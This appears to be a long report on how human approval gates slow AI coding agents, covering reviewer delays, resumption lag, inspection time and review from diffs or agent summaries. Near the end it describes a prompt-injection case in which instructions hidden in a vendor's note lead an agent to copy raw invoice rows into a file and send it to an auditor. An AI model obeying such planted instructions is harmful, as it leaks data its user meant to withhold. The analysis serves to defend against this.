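A person who is already at the screen takes seconds to decide on one action. In a user study for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to decide on all 18 of an agent's actions spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. The participants were already there for the experiment, so these times don't include waiting for a reviewer to arrive.

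Most field data measure the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it, which includes waiting, inspection and any revisions. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) analysed pull requests that five coding agents opened in public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for merged pull requests that had received a review or a comment.

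The very fast merges are poor evidence that reviewers respond quickly. Bots probably merged some of these changes, and in other cases the developer who launched the agent may have been watching it work. The 2.2-hour median is closer to the delay when an agent must wait for human approval, although bots wrote some of the comments.

Delays also depend heavily on the repository. Russo attributes about two-fifths of the variation in the time to resolve agent pull requests to differences between repositories, after accounting for the size of the change, the agent and other observable features. When waits run to several hours, they are typically about 2.8 times as long in a repository that is one standard deviation slower than the average. A company can predict its own approval delays better by measuring them than by relying on an average over public projects, which could easily be wrong by a factor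 of three.

Rejections take much longer than approvals. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to fix slow software, found a median of 1.2 hours to a merge and 24.3 hours to a rejection. More than a quarter of the rejections took over a week. Some of these were automatic closures of requests that nobody answered, because the coding agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity.

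Comparisons with human work are less informative than they look. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent pull requests had a lower median time to merge than human ones in every month it covered, but people also reviewed a smaller share of the agent pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' work merged faster in every quarter, but the overall difference was negligible.

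### Continuing without an answer

Waiting for a reviewer delays a job less if the agent can keep working. Suppose the agents on the payment job continue past each gate while their requests wait 24 minutes. At three minutes per step, an agent completes eight steps before the reviewer starts. If she rejects 30% of requests, the rate in El-Ramly's example, an average of 2.4 of those steps are wasted at each gate, or 96 over 40 gates. That waste is worth accepting to avoid most of 16 hours of waiting. If the harness can discard the extra work cleanly, a rejection causes little more delay than stopping would have, since a blocked agent would have done nothing in that time.

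If an agent keeps working while it waits for a reviewer, a longer wait means more wasted work if the reviewer rejects what it built on. Overnight, an agent could complete more than 300 steps that build on a mistake. If rejections take longer than approvals, as they do for pull requests, the agent adds the most to work that it will have to discard.

If agents keep working while they wait for approval, the queue can also grow without limit. Six agents that each send a request every half hour create 72 minutes of review per hour if each request takes six minutes to review. The backlog then grows by two requests an hour and reaches 16 by the end of an eight-hour day. Blocking gates would prevent this by slowing the agents down until the reviewer could keep up. Allowing each agent only one or two unanswered requests also limits the queue, and it caps the amount of work at risk.

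*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a similar control for a whole organisation. The organisation would set a maximum review load per person and track how long requests have waited for approval. When the load exceeds the maximum, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions without adding them to the queue.

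The machine could also decide whether its question is worth an interruption. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that consider the length of the operator's queue before joining it. This could suit optional questions but not required approvals, because an agent that can skip those when the reviewer is busy can act without approval.

Treating silence as consent caps the wait for a reviewer, but only for the actions it covers. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software announced that it would arm or fire a weapon and went ahead unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Problems elsewhere that the operator hadn't noticed still cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36%.

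### Answering requests in batches

If a reviewer opens the queue once an hour, requests wait half an hour on average, but she can review several together and spend the fixed part of the review time only once. On the payment job, a 10-step segment takes 7.5 minutes to review, five of them fixed. Reviewing four consecutive segments together takes 15 minutes instead of 30, which saves two and a half hours over the whole job.

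Batching one agent's requests means the agent has to continue past three out of four gates. If the first segment in a batch is wrong, the next three may be wrong too. With a step error rate of 0.5% and a reviewer who catches every error, the agent throws away about 28 later steps over the job, or 85 minutes of work. At an error rate of 2%, it throws away about 97, or nearly five hours of work. Batching requests from different agents avoids this rework because each agent can stop at its own gate. But it saves the reviewer much less time, since she has to reacquaint herself with each task separately.

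## Getting back into an interrupted task

Before a reviewer can judge a request, she has to remember what the task was for and how far the agent had got. Resumption lag is the time between her return to an interrupted task and her first useful action. In a laboratory, that action is usually a mouse click. At an approval gate, it might be opening the file the agent was supposed to change. The time she then spends on the file counts as inspection rather than resumption lag.

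Resumption lag probably accounts for most of the fixed review time, set at 5 minutes per gate for the payment job. Total review time depends heavily on that number. With a gate every 20 steps, the 400-step job takes 200 minutes to review. That would rise to 400 minutes if the fixed time were 15 minutes per gate, and fall to 120 if it were one minute.

### Why people lose track of a goal

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people store their goals in ordinary memory, where they fade like other memories. Each goal has a level of activation, which rises when the person uses the goal and falls with time. The most active goal determines what the person does next.

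Old goals fade gradually, so they compete with the current one. Altmann and Trafton call the average activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. A person will usually retrieve a goal that is above this level, but activation fluctuates, so she sometimes retrieves a weaker one instead. A goal she has set aside for a while sinks below the interference level, and she then needs a cue to retrieve it. The cue has to be present when she leaves the task, so that she can link the goal to it, and again when she comes back.

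A failing refund test on the screen could be a cue that helps the developer on the payment job resume. Even trivial cues seem to help. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) cites an experiment in which people took longer to resume when the mouse pointer had moved from the last button they clicked to a corner of the screen.

### Interruptions of up to a minute

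The model predicts that lag grows with the length of an interruption, quickly at first and then more slowly. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested this with students who were programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse.

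In the first experiment, 12 students took 1.55 seconds on average to make their first click after an interruption. Without interruptions, they took 0.95 seconds between clicks, so each interruption cost about 0.6 seconds. The second experiment used interruptions of between 3 and 58 seconds, and a logarithmic curve fitted the average lags almost perfectly:

lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189 × ln(seconds away)

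Doubling the length of an interruption therefore adds about 0.13 seconds. Most of the increase came early, and the curve began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. Students also made more mistakes after longer interruptions. Their first click was wrong 2% of the time after 3 seconds away and 10% after 58 seconds.

A third experiment, with 36 students, varied what they did during the interruption. The average lag was 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane task and 1.79 after comparing spoken letters. Lag also grew with the length of the interruption more than three times as fast for the letter task as for a blank screen. Monk and colleagues attribute these differences to people reminding themselves of the goal when they have attention to spare. Using a different puzzle, Hodgetts and Jones also found, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, that longer interruptions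 and more complex ones each made people slower to resume.

Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute. If their curve did hold for longer ones, someone returning after an hour would need 2.6 seconds to remember which button comes next on a screen that looks the same as before. A developer returning to a payment migration has to remember a plan and the code it applies to, which probably takes minutes.

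### Programmers returning to their own code

Parnin and Rugaber studied this longer kind of recovery in about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. They counted a new session after at least 15 minutes of inactivity and measured "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first edit. Among sessions that contained any editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

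In more detailed data from 12 of the programmers, they made an edit before looking at any other part of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. They typically visited about seven places first. They made a change within five minutes in 57% of sessions when they went back to the method (a named block of code) they had last edited, compared with 41% when they looked elsewhere first.

Edit lag overstates the time it takes to recover from an interruption. Some programmers were starting new work or spending half an hour on debugging, which is useful work. The recordings also covered only the programming environment, so a programmer reading documentation in a browser appeared to be taking a break. A reviewer may need less time because she doesn't have to edit anything, but she may never have seen the code before because the agent wrote it.

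Interruptions can also do harm that doesn't show up in the hours worked. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) cites a study by Mark, Gudith and Klocke in which interrupted people kept up by working faster, with more stress, frustration and effort. A reviewer who makes up for lost time this way might inspect the work less carefully.

### Where the 10-to-60-minute figures come from

Articles about developers often give exact times for recovering from an interruption. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) gives 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work, and attributes these times to *Breaking the Flow*, a 2024 paper by Meyer and colleagues. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* attributes slightly different figures to the same paper, with 10 to 15 minutes to return to editing and 30 to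 45 minutes to recover the full context.

*Breaking the Flow* contains none of these figures and was written by different people, Ma, Huang and Leach (2024). They gave 20 students programming exercises in a two-hour laboratory session and interrupted them with pop-up messages and visitors. Two kinds of pop-up, both apparently about requests from the professor in charge, each added about 165 seconds to the time spent on a code-comprehension problem. That figure probably includes the time to read and answer the message. Visitors had no significant effect on these problems.

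The results for code review, the exercise closest to an approval gate, were erratic. Among students who got one kind of pop-up, those who also had a visitor finished half an hour sooner than those who didn't. Chance is a likely explanation, given so few participants.

Parnin and Rugaber trace the common figure of 15 minutes to van Solingen's 1998 study of several software companies. *Programmer Interrupted* describes the evidence as interviews with programmers, so the figure is roughly what developers told researchers. That is weak support, but the estimates of 30 to 60 minutes have no identifiable source. The 5 minutes assumed for the payment job is no better supported, so any forecast should be repeated with both lower and higher values.

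### When the work has changed in the meantime

Most of this research assumes that the task stays as the person left it, but an agent keeps changing the work while the person is away. In Hapuarachchi and Edwards's example, someone asks an agent to make a worksheet generator keep its line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. To notice this, the person has to remember both parts of the request and find out what the agent did about each.

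Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish three parts of returning to an agent's work:

- Execution continuity means that the agent's process is still running. Ordinary terminal software can already ensure this.
- Workspace recognition means finding the right piece of work again, which gets harder as the number of agents grows.
- Context recovery means working out the original goal, the relevant changes and a sensible next instruction.

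Context recovery accounts for most of the resumption lag at an approval gate. It overlaps with inspection because the developer has to look at some of the changes to tell which are relevant. Researchers timing the two separately would have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards built Omo, software that gives each piece of agent work a fixed place, such as a desk in a virtual room. They hope the place will remind people what they meant to do there, but they haven't yet tested this on other users. In their own use, a label on one desk still read "working" after the agent had finished, so they advise treating such labels only as a hint about where to look. In the study they plan, they would count a return to a task as successful only if the person can state the goal, explain what changed and give an appropriate next instruction. That is a better test for an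 approval gate than the time to the first click, because a reviewer who has forgotten half the request can still approve it quickly.

Approval gates have an advantage over most interruptions because the developer usually leaves right after instructing the agent. She can therefore choose when to stop, and her instructions remain as a written reminder. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume their work. A summary from the agent could serve the same purpose.

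### Staying with the agent during short waits

The developer could avoid resumption lag by watching the agent until it needs her, but this makes sense only when the wait is shorter than the time she would need to get back into the task. If returning takes her 5 minutes, she should stay for a one-minute segment and leave for a 30-minute one. In practice she often doesn't know how long the wait will be.

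In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these short, unpredictable intervals micro-waits. They interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors, but many found its output hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, which sometimes held their attention longer than they intended.

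Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat next to the agent's own chat. It lists decisions the agent has made without being told to, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions about the work so far. It can't change the work. Sixteen people used an agent to make videos or build small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
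| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, early enough to correct it before reviewing the result. But the higher mental demand suggests that Sidecar replaced some of the effort of returning to the task with effort during the wait, time the developer could otherwise have spent on something else.

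The study recorded which tab people had open but not how long they took to resume, so it can't show whether Sidecar shortened resumption lag. Each person also had only one session, and five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The waits were short, whereas a developer whose agent works for an hour between gates will almost certainly leave and will need to catch up when she returns.

A developer may keep part of her attention on the agent even while she is away. Six of the 16 participants described having to interrupt a side task to check on the agent, and one said her attention was "everywhere". Measuring only the minutes after she returns would miss this divided attention.

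### Does the lag grow with the task?

The main question for total approval time is whether the developer needs longer to get back into the task at step 700 than at step 100. None of these studies timed people returning to the same job at such different stages, so the answer has to be inferred from what causes the lag.

The table compares four possibilities for the payment job, counting only resumption lag. In all four, the agent takes three minutes per step and a reviewer is free as soon as the agent stops. In the second row, the lag is 4 minutes after an hour's absence and increases by one minute each time the absence doubles. All the values are illustrative.

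| What determines the lag | Gate every 20 steps: 400 / 800 steps | Four gates: 400 / 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: always 4 minutes | 80 / 160 min | 16 / 16 min |
| Length of absence | 80 / 160 min | 25 / 29 min |
| Work since the last gate: 12 seconds per step | 80 / 160 min | 80 / 160 min |
| All work so far: 4 minutes plus 1 per 100 steps | 122 / 324 min | 26 / 36 min |

With a gate every 20 steps, the developer is away for an hour and misses 20 steps of work before each gate, however long the job is. If her lag depends on the time away or the steps missed, it is the same at every gate, so the total grows linearly with the length of the job. The total grows faster only if she has to recall the job's whole history at each gate, in which case the growth exponent in the last row is about 1.41.

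The causes of the lag also differ in how much time the reviewer saves by having fewer gates. She saves the most if the lag is constant. If the lag is proportional to how much the agent has changed since her last visit, she saves none, because with fewer gates she has proportionally more work to catch up on at each one.

The evidence suggests that the lag in resuming a task grows slowly with the length of the absence, or not at all. Monk and colleagues found that the lag levelled off by the time interruptions lasted half a minute, and Ma and colleagues cite studies of software developers by Abad and others in which the length of an interruption made no difference. If the lag follows a similar pattern here, longer queues for a reviewer would lengthen absences but add little to it.

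Monk and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people resumed a task faster when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they kept the task in mind. Closer approval gates could therefore make each return easier, but those interruptions lasted seconds, and a developer who does other work for an hour between gates probably won't keep the payment plan in mind.

The amount of change is likely to matter more, since somebody who missed 200 steps has more to learn than somebody who missed 20. How much of the whole job the reviewer must recall depends on how it is organised. She may need little of it if the refund code is separate from the checkout page, but most of it if the agent is changing a data format that every part of the shop uses.

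### Reloading the agent's context

The agent also has to get back into the task, since a language model keeps no state between calls. The simplest solution is for the harness to send the model the entire history at every step.

According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the total input for a chain of *n* dependent steps grows in proportion to *n*<sup>2</sup> if the model rereads the full history at each step, but only in proportion to *n* if each step receives just the results it depends on. Suppose each step of the payment job adds 500 tokens to the history. A model that rereads everything would read about 40 million tokens over 400 steps and 160 million over 800. If each step needed only the previous step's result, the totals would be 200,000 and 400,000.

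In experiments with GPT-6 Astra on chains of mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that passing on only the needed results reduces the input. In a coding task it's harder to know what a step will need, because a decision from step 12 may matter at step 300. Many harnesses instead shorten the history when it gets too long. This limits the input per step, so total input grows linearly with the number of steps, but the agent can lose a detail it needs later.

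Full replay is expensive even without approval gates, though caching greatly reduces the price of repeated input. A gate adds to the cost when the wait for approval outlasts the cache, which expired after five minutes in the production service described earlier.

Suppose the payment job has a gate every 20 steps and every answer comes after the cache has expired. At that service's prices, reloading the context after each gate costs about $12 over 400 steps and $49 over 800. If every answer came in time, reading the context from the cache would cost less than $1 for the shorter job and less than $4 for the longer one. Either way, doubling the job's length roughly quadruples the cost, because there are twice as many gates and the contexts are on average twice as long. These amounts are small compared with the reviewer's pay, which at $50 an hour is $167 for her 200 minutes on the shorter job.

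The agent may also resume a task badly, especially if it does other work while it waits. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 200 programming tasks. In one condition, each agent received all of a task's requests in a row. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same repository between those requests. Each task had its own copy of the files, but all the tasks shared one conversation.

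When the agents switched between tasks, their success rate fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points (range 6 to 15), and their runs cost more. Some confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had already done. In OpenCode, one of the harnesses, a module that selected the relevant history and kept a short summary of each task's state raised the success rate by 5.5 to 15.5 points.

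An agent that stops at a gate and waits avoids this confusion, because nothing is added to its conversation except the reviewer's answer. The risk arises when a team uses the waiting time to give the agent another task in the same conversation. Giving each task its own conversation would keep the requirements apart, and the agent could still work on something else while it waits. Otherwise, the time saved may be lost when the developer rejects work and has to inspect it again.

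## How inspection time grows with the amount of work

The formula for the payment job adds a quarter of a minute of inspection for every step, however large the segment. This makes inspection time strictly proportional to the amount of work, which may be wrong. This section covers a developer who has already got back into the task and works from raw output, such as the diff, the test log and the running shop, without a summary from the agent.

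The time reviewers spend on a large segment can differ from the time they would need to catch the same share of defects as in a small one. A developer who spends ten minutes on every change probably misses a larger share of the defects in the large ones.

The fixed time that each review takes makes both kinds of time hard to measure. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper on an AI review assistant, identifies context switching as the largest part of that fixed time. In the payment job example, a 20-step review takes 10 minutes and a 100-step review takes 30. Anyone who timed only whole reviews would calculate a growth exponent of 0.68, even though inspection time grows exactly linearly.

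### Reading speed

The best-known figures on reading speed come from an older study of code review at Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives 200 lines as a good limit for one review and 400 as the maximum, and recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. According to the blog mikeconley.ca, reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average. Above 450 lines an hour, defects found per line were below average in 87% of cases. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less, with wide variation, and noted that effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour.

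If the payment job changes 1,200 lines, the developer needs four hours to read them at 300 lines an hour, or 2.4 hours at 500. To finish in the 100 minutes assumed so far, she would have to read 720 lines an hour, so a quarter of a minute per step may be too little for a careful check. If she also stops after each hour, four hours of reading takes four sittings, and she has to get back into the task each time.

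AgileConnection says large reviews have poorer results because reviewers won't spend long enough on them. If that is the whole explanation, a reviewer who kept to a steady speed would find the same share of defects in a review of any size, and the time needed would be proportional to the number of lines. But large changes may also contain more routine code with fewer defects to find. Testing the explanation would require reviewers to read small and large changes at the same speed, with a known number of defects in each.

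### Attention per file

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the files they did comment on.

Reviewers may read a file carefully without commenting on it, so Rahman and colleagues also checked which files developers later changed to fix a bug. The share of files that later needed a fix rose from 56.7% for the first file in a pull request to 61.5% for the thirtieth. It was lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in very small and very large ones. These differences are modest, and files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix.

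An earlier experiment gives better evidence that reviewers miss defects late in a change, because the researchers planted the defects themselves. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed code with two defects in different files. The odds of finding one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but position made no difference for the other type. A reviewer could partly avoid this effect by reading the riskiest files first.

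### Merge times and comment counts

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found no relationship between the size of a pull request and its time to merge in 845,316 pull requests, and confirmed this with 401,790 code reviews from two other platforms. These data can't show how inspection time grows with size, because time to merge includes the wait for a reviewer, which can easily be many times longer than the inspection.

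Comment counts are a closer measure of the reviewer's effort. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews and comments on 33,707 pull requests by coding agents. The count correlated with the size of the change at about 0.6, so size accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the count.

Dao and colleagues also tried to predict from size alone which pull requests would be in the top 20% for effort. They scored predictions by how often a high-effort request ranked above one outside the top 20%, so guessing would score 0.5. Size scored 0.93 on later pull requests but only 0.65 on repositories the model had not seen. A line of code apparently takes much more effort to review in some projects than in others.

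Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* that size and other features visible when a pull request opens explained only a modest part of the variation in comment counts and merge times. They suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits matter a great deal.

Many agent pull requests receive almost no inspection. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3% merged within a minute. These had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest. Russo found that 9.6% of agent pull requests merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. A manager can't use such short times to estimate how long an adequate check takes.

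Larger agent changes also seem to fail more often. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), unmerged pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones, though the difference was small. Several of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev, so their results are not fully independent. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studies that use AIDev still report opposite results on change size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, repositories and thresholds they choose.

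### How developers limit inspection

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gives some reasons why the time people spend on inspection differs from the time it needs. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The same 500 lines could therefore take an hour or a minute to inspect, depending on what the code was for.

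Developers found agent code slower to review than their own because they had not written it. One spent a long time understanding the code just to change a font size. Most of that time would be the same whether the change was one line or ten, which is another reason not to expect review time to be proportional to the number of lines.

To save time, developers skimmed. One looked only at the names and inputs of new functions before submitting code and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed a plan they had approved. They also split work into small pieces to keep each review manageable.

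Two developers said they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. This adds more inspection time to large segments, since they are more likely to need a fix. Suppose the step error rate is 0.5%, the developer catches every error, and each segment with an error needs only one repair and one full second inspection. With four gates, inspection takes 139 minutes on the 400-step job and 327 on the 800-step job, so the time grows with an exponent of 1.23. With a gate every 20 steps, it takes 110 and 219 minutes, so the growth is linear.

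We can't estimate an exponent from these interviews because nobody timed the reviews. The developers also delegated mostly small tasks, so they had little experience of inspecting hundreds of steps at once.

### Confident reviewers who missed defects

A quick check can miss defects in an agent's code. In a controlled experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit and test it, and question the agent. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run before submitting their work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

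Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after failures as after successes, so a reviewer's own opinion is a poor guide to whether she has checked enough.

One defect resembles a mistake the agent could make on the payment job. The code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

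*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites this experiment and attributes the missed defects to generic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown of the 43 failures:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
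| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Generic or minimal checking accounts for about two-thirds of the failures. In the other third, participants had looked at specific risks, and spending more time on the same kind of check might not have helped.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The difference overstates the extra inspection needed, because the longer time includes repairing the code and checking it again. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The experiment shows that a confident reviewer may spend far too little time, even on a single function. It can't show how the necessary time grows with the amount of code, because all the tasks were short and the researchers did not vary their size.

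### Why longer segments may cost more per step

One reason inspection time can grow faster than the number of steps is that steps can affect each other. Suppose each step takes a quarter of a minute to inspect, each pair of steps has a 1% chance of interacting, and each interaction takes another quarter of a minute to check. A 100-step segment has 4,950 pairs and about 50 interactions, so inspection takes about 37 minutes instead of 25. A 200-step segment has about 199 interactions and takes about 100 minutes instead of 50. Doubling the segment's length therefore multiplies inspection time by about 2.7, which means that over this range inspection time grows roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.4.

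Placing gates closer together does not remove these interactions. The 400-step job has 79,800 pairs of steps, and with a gate every 20 steps, fewer than 5% of them fall within a single segment. For the other pairs, the developer has to check the later step against work she has already approved or leave the interaction unchecked. In well-organised code, though, each step may interact with only a few others however long the job is, in which case the extra inspection time grows linearly.

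Reviewers sometimes look beyond the change they are reviewing. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests named existing code outside the change. The odds were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files, which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%. The true share is probably higher because the method misses many such references, but the increase with repository size is small. This is only indirect evidence about inspection time, because Farrag measured the size of the repository, not of the change, and counted comments instead of minutes.

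Later work can also depend on earlier choices. If the agent decides at step 30 to store prices without tax, the developer has to know that to judge whether a refund calculation at step 300 is right. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model annotated 95 failed runs. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared later, after about another two-thirds of the run. In 74 of the runs, the agent kept the resulting wrong information and used it again.

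In the payment job, those proportions would put the fault near step 72 and its symptom about 270 steps later. A developer who notices the symptom may have to read back through most of the work in between. But the proportions come only from failed runs, most of which were much shorter than 400 steps.

### Why they may cost less per step

Repetition makes a large change quicker to inspect. If the agent replaces the same call to the old payment provider in 40 files, the developer can study the first few replacements and then check that the rest follow the pattern. Pansuriya and colleagues note that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one may take longer if it raises a design question. But if one of the 40 files needed different treatment, a developer who is looking only for the pattern may approve it by mistake.

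Tests can also check many steps at once. A test that buys an item and refunds it checks the combined result of the agent's changes to the checkout, and a reviewer can see whether it passed in a few seconds, whether the agent took 20 steps or 200. One developer in the Microsoft interviews argued that with guaranteed tests, nobody would need to read the code.

Tests save inspection time without lowering the share of defects caught, but only for the behaviour they cover. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks. Somebody therefore has to make sure that the tests cover the requirements, and that work grows as the job adds features.

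### The growth exponent for inspection

For an adequate check of raw output, an exponent of about 1 is the most reasonable assumption, but the evidence for it is weak. The main evidence is the Cisco finding that reviewers catch fewer defects when they read faster, which suggests that each line needs a certain amount of time. Interactions between parts of the work and dependence on earlier choices could push the exponent above 1, while repetition and good tests could push it below. No study found so far has timed reviewers on agent work of different sizes while holding constant the share of defects they catch.

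The time reviewers actually spend probably grows with the size of a change at an exponent below 1, since they comment less on each file as changes get larger, but no data support a particular value. A team that fits a curve to its own review times may therefore be measuring how much its reviewers skim.

The table shows inspection time alone for three exponents. In every case, a 20-step segment takes 5 minutes to inspect, and the developer inspects only new work, and only once.

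| Exponent for one segment | Gate every 20 steps: 400 / 800 steps | Four gates: 400 / 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 / 200 min | 72 / 126 min |
| 1.0 | 100 / 200 min | 100 / 200 min |
| 1.2 | 100 / 200 min | 138 / 317 min |

The exponent matters only when segments get longer as the job gets longer. With four gates, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 adds nearly two hours of inspection to the 800-step job.

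## Reviewing from agent-written summaries and diffs

So far the developer on the payment job has inspected raw output, at a quarter of a minute per step. She could instead read a diff or the agent's own summary. That would cut inspection time, and might also make it grow more slowly with the length of the task, because a summary of 800 steps needn't be twice as long as a summary of 400. But the shorter version may leave out the error she needed to see.

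### What each presentation keeps and loses

| Presentation | What the reviewer sees | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every recorded command, result and note, in order | Important steps buried among hundreds of others |
| Diff | The net change to each file | Commands, data read, abandoned attempts, effects outside the files |
| Plan with deviations marked | Which items the agent completed, changed or dropped | Mistakes in an item carried out as planned; unmarked deviations |
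| Agent-written summary | The agent's account of what it did and why | Whatever the agent left out or got wrong |
| Summary with linked evidence | The same account, with a command, file or test result behind each claim | Facts that no claim mentions |

Reading a full trace is rarely practical. The context of the 261-step session described earlier held 166,721 tokens, or roughly 125,000 words, which would take more than eight hours to read at 250 words a minute.

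A plan can stay short however long the agent works. If the developer approved a plan of twelve items at step 40, checking those items takes about as long after 800 steps as after 400. At a later gate, she might see one item flagged because the agent switched off the old payment provider before refunds worked with the new one.

### Why a diff can grow more slowly than the task

Only 130 of the payment job's 400 steps are edits. Most of the others, such as reading code and running tests, leave nothing in the diff. The diff is therefore quicker to read than the trace, but it grows at the same rate, because an 800-step job of the same kind has 260 edits.

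The diff grows more slowly than the task because later edits overwrite earlier ones. If the agent writes a refund function at step 90, rewrites it at step 150 and repairs it at step 310, the final diff contains only the last version. An edit that the agent later undoes doesn't appear in it.

Suppose the job involves 200 places in the code and each edit changes one of them at random. After *e* edits, the expected number of changed places is

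200 × (1 − (1 − 1/200)<sup>*e*</sup>)

The table applies this to each segment and adds up the changes that the developer reads at all the gates.

| Gates | Changes to read, 400 steps | Changes to read, 800 steps | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 96 | 146 | 0.61 |
| Four in all | 120 | 222 | 0.89 |
| Every 20 steps | 128 | 256 | 1.00 |

Placing gates closer together removes the saving, because edits can cancel out only within a segment. With a gate every 20 steps, the developer reads all three versions of the refund function.

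The saving also depends on why the job is longer. If the 800-step job covers two shops and involves 400 places, a single diff at the end contains 191 changes, twice as many as for one shop. So the diff grows more slowly than the number of steps only when the extra steps revisit the same places.

### What a diff leaves out

On the payment job, the agent might run a test charge on a real card, or tell the new provider to send live payment notices to the wrong address. Neither action changes the shop's code. The agent might also copy customer records into a temporary file to investigate a bug, then delete the file, and the diff would show neither step.

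A diff also can't show whether a new test passed or which files the agent should have changed but didn't.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the harm depends on several steps. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient. To spot the problem, the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from. A diff might include report.csv, but it wouldn't show where the agent was about to send it.

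### Three user studies of a shorter trace

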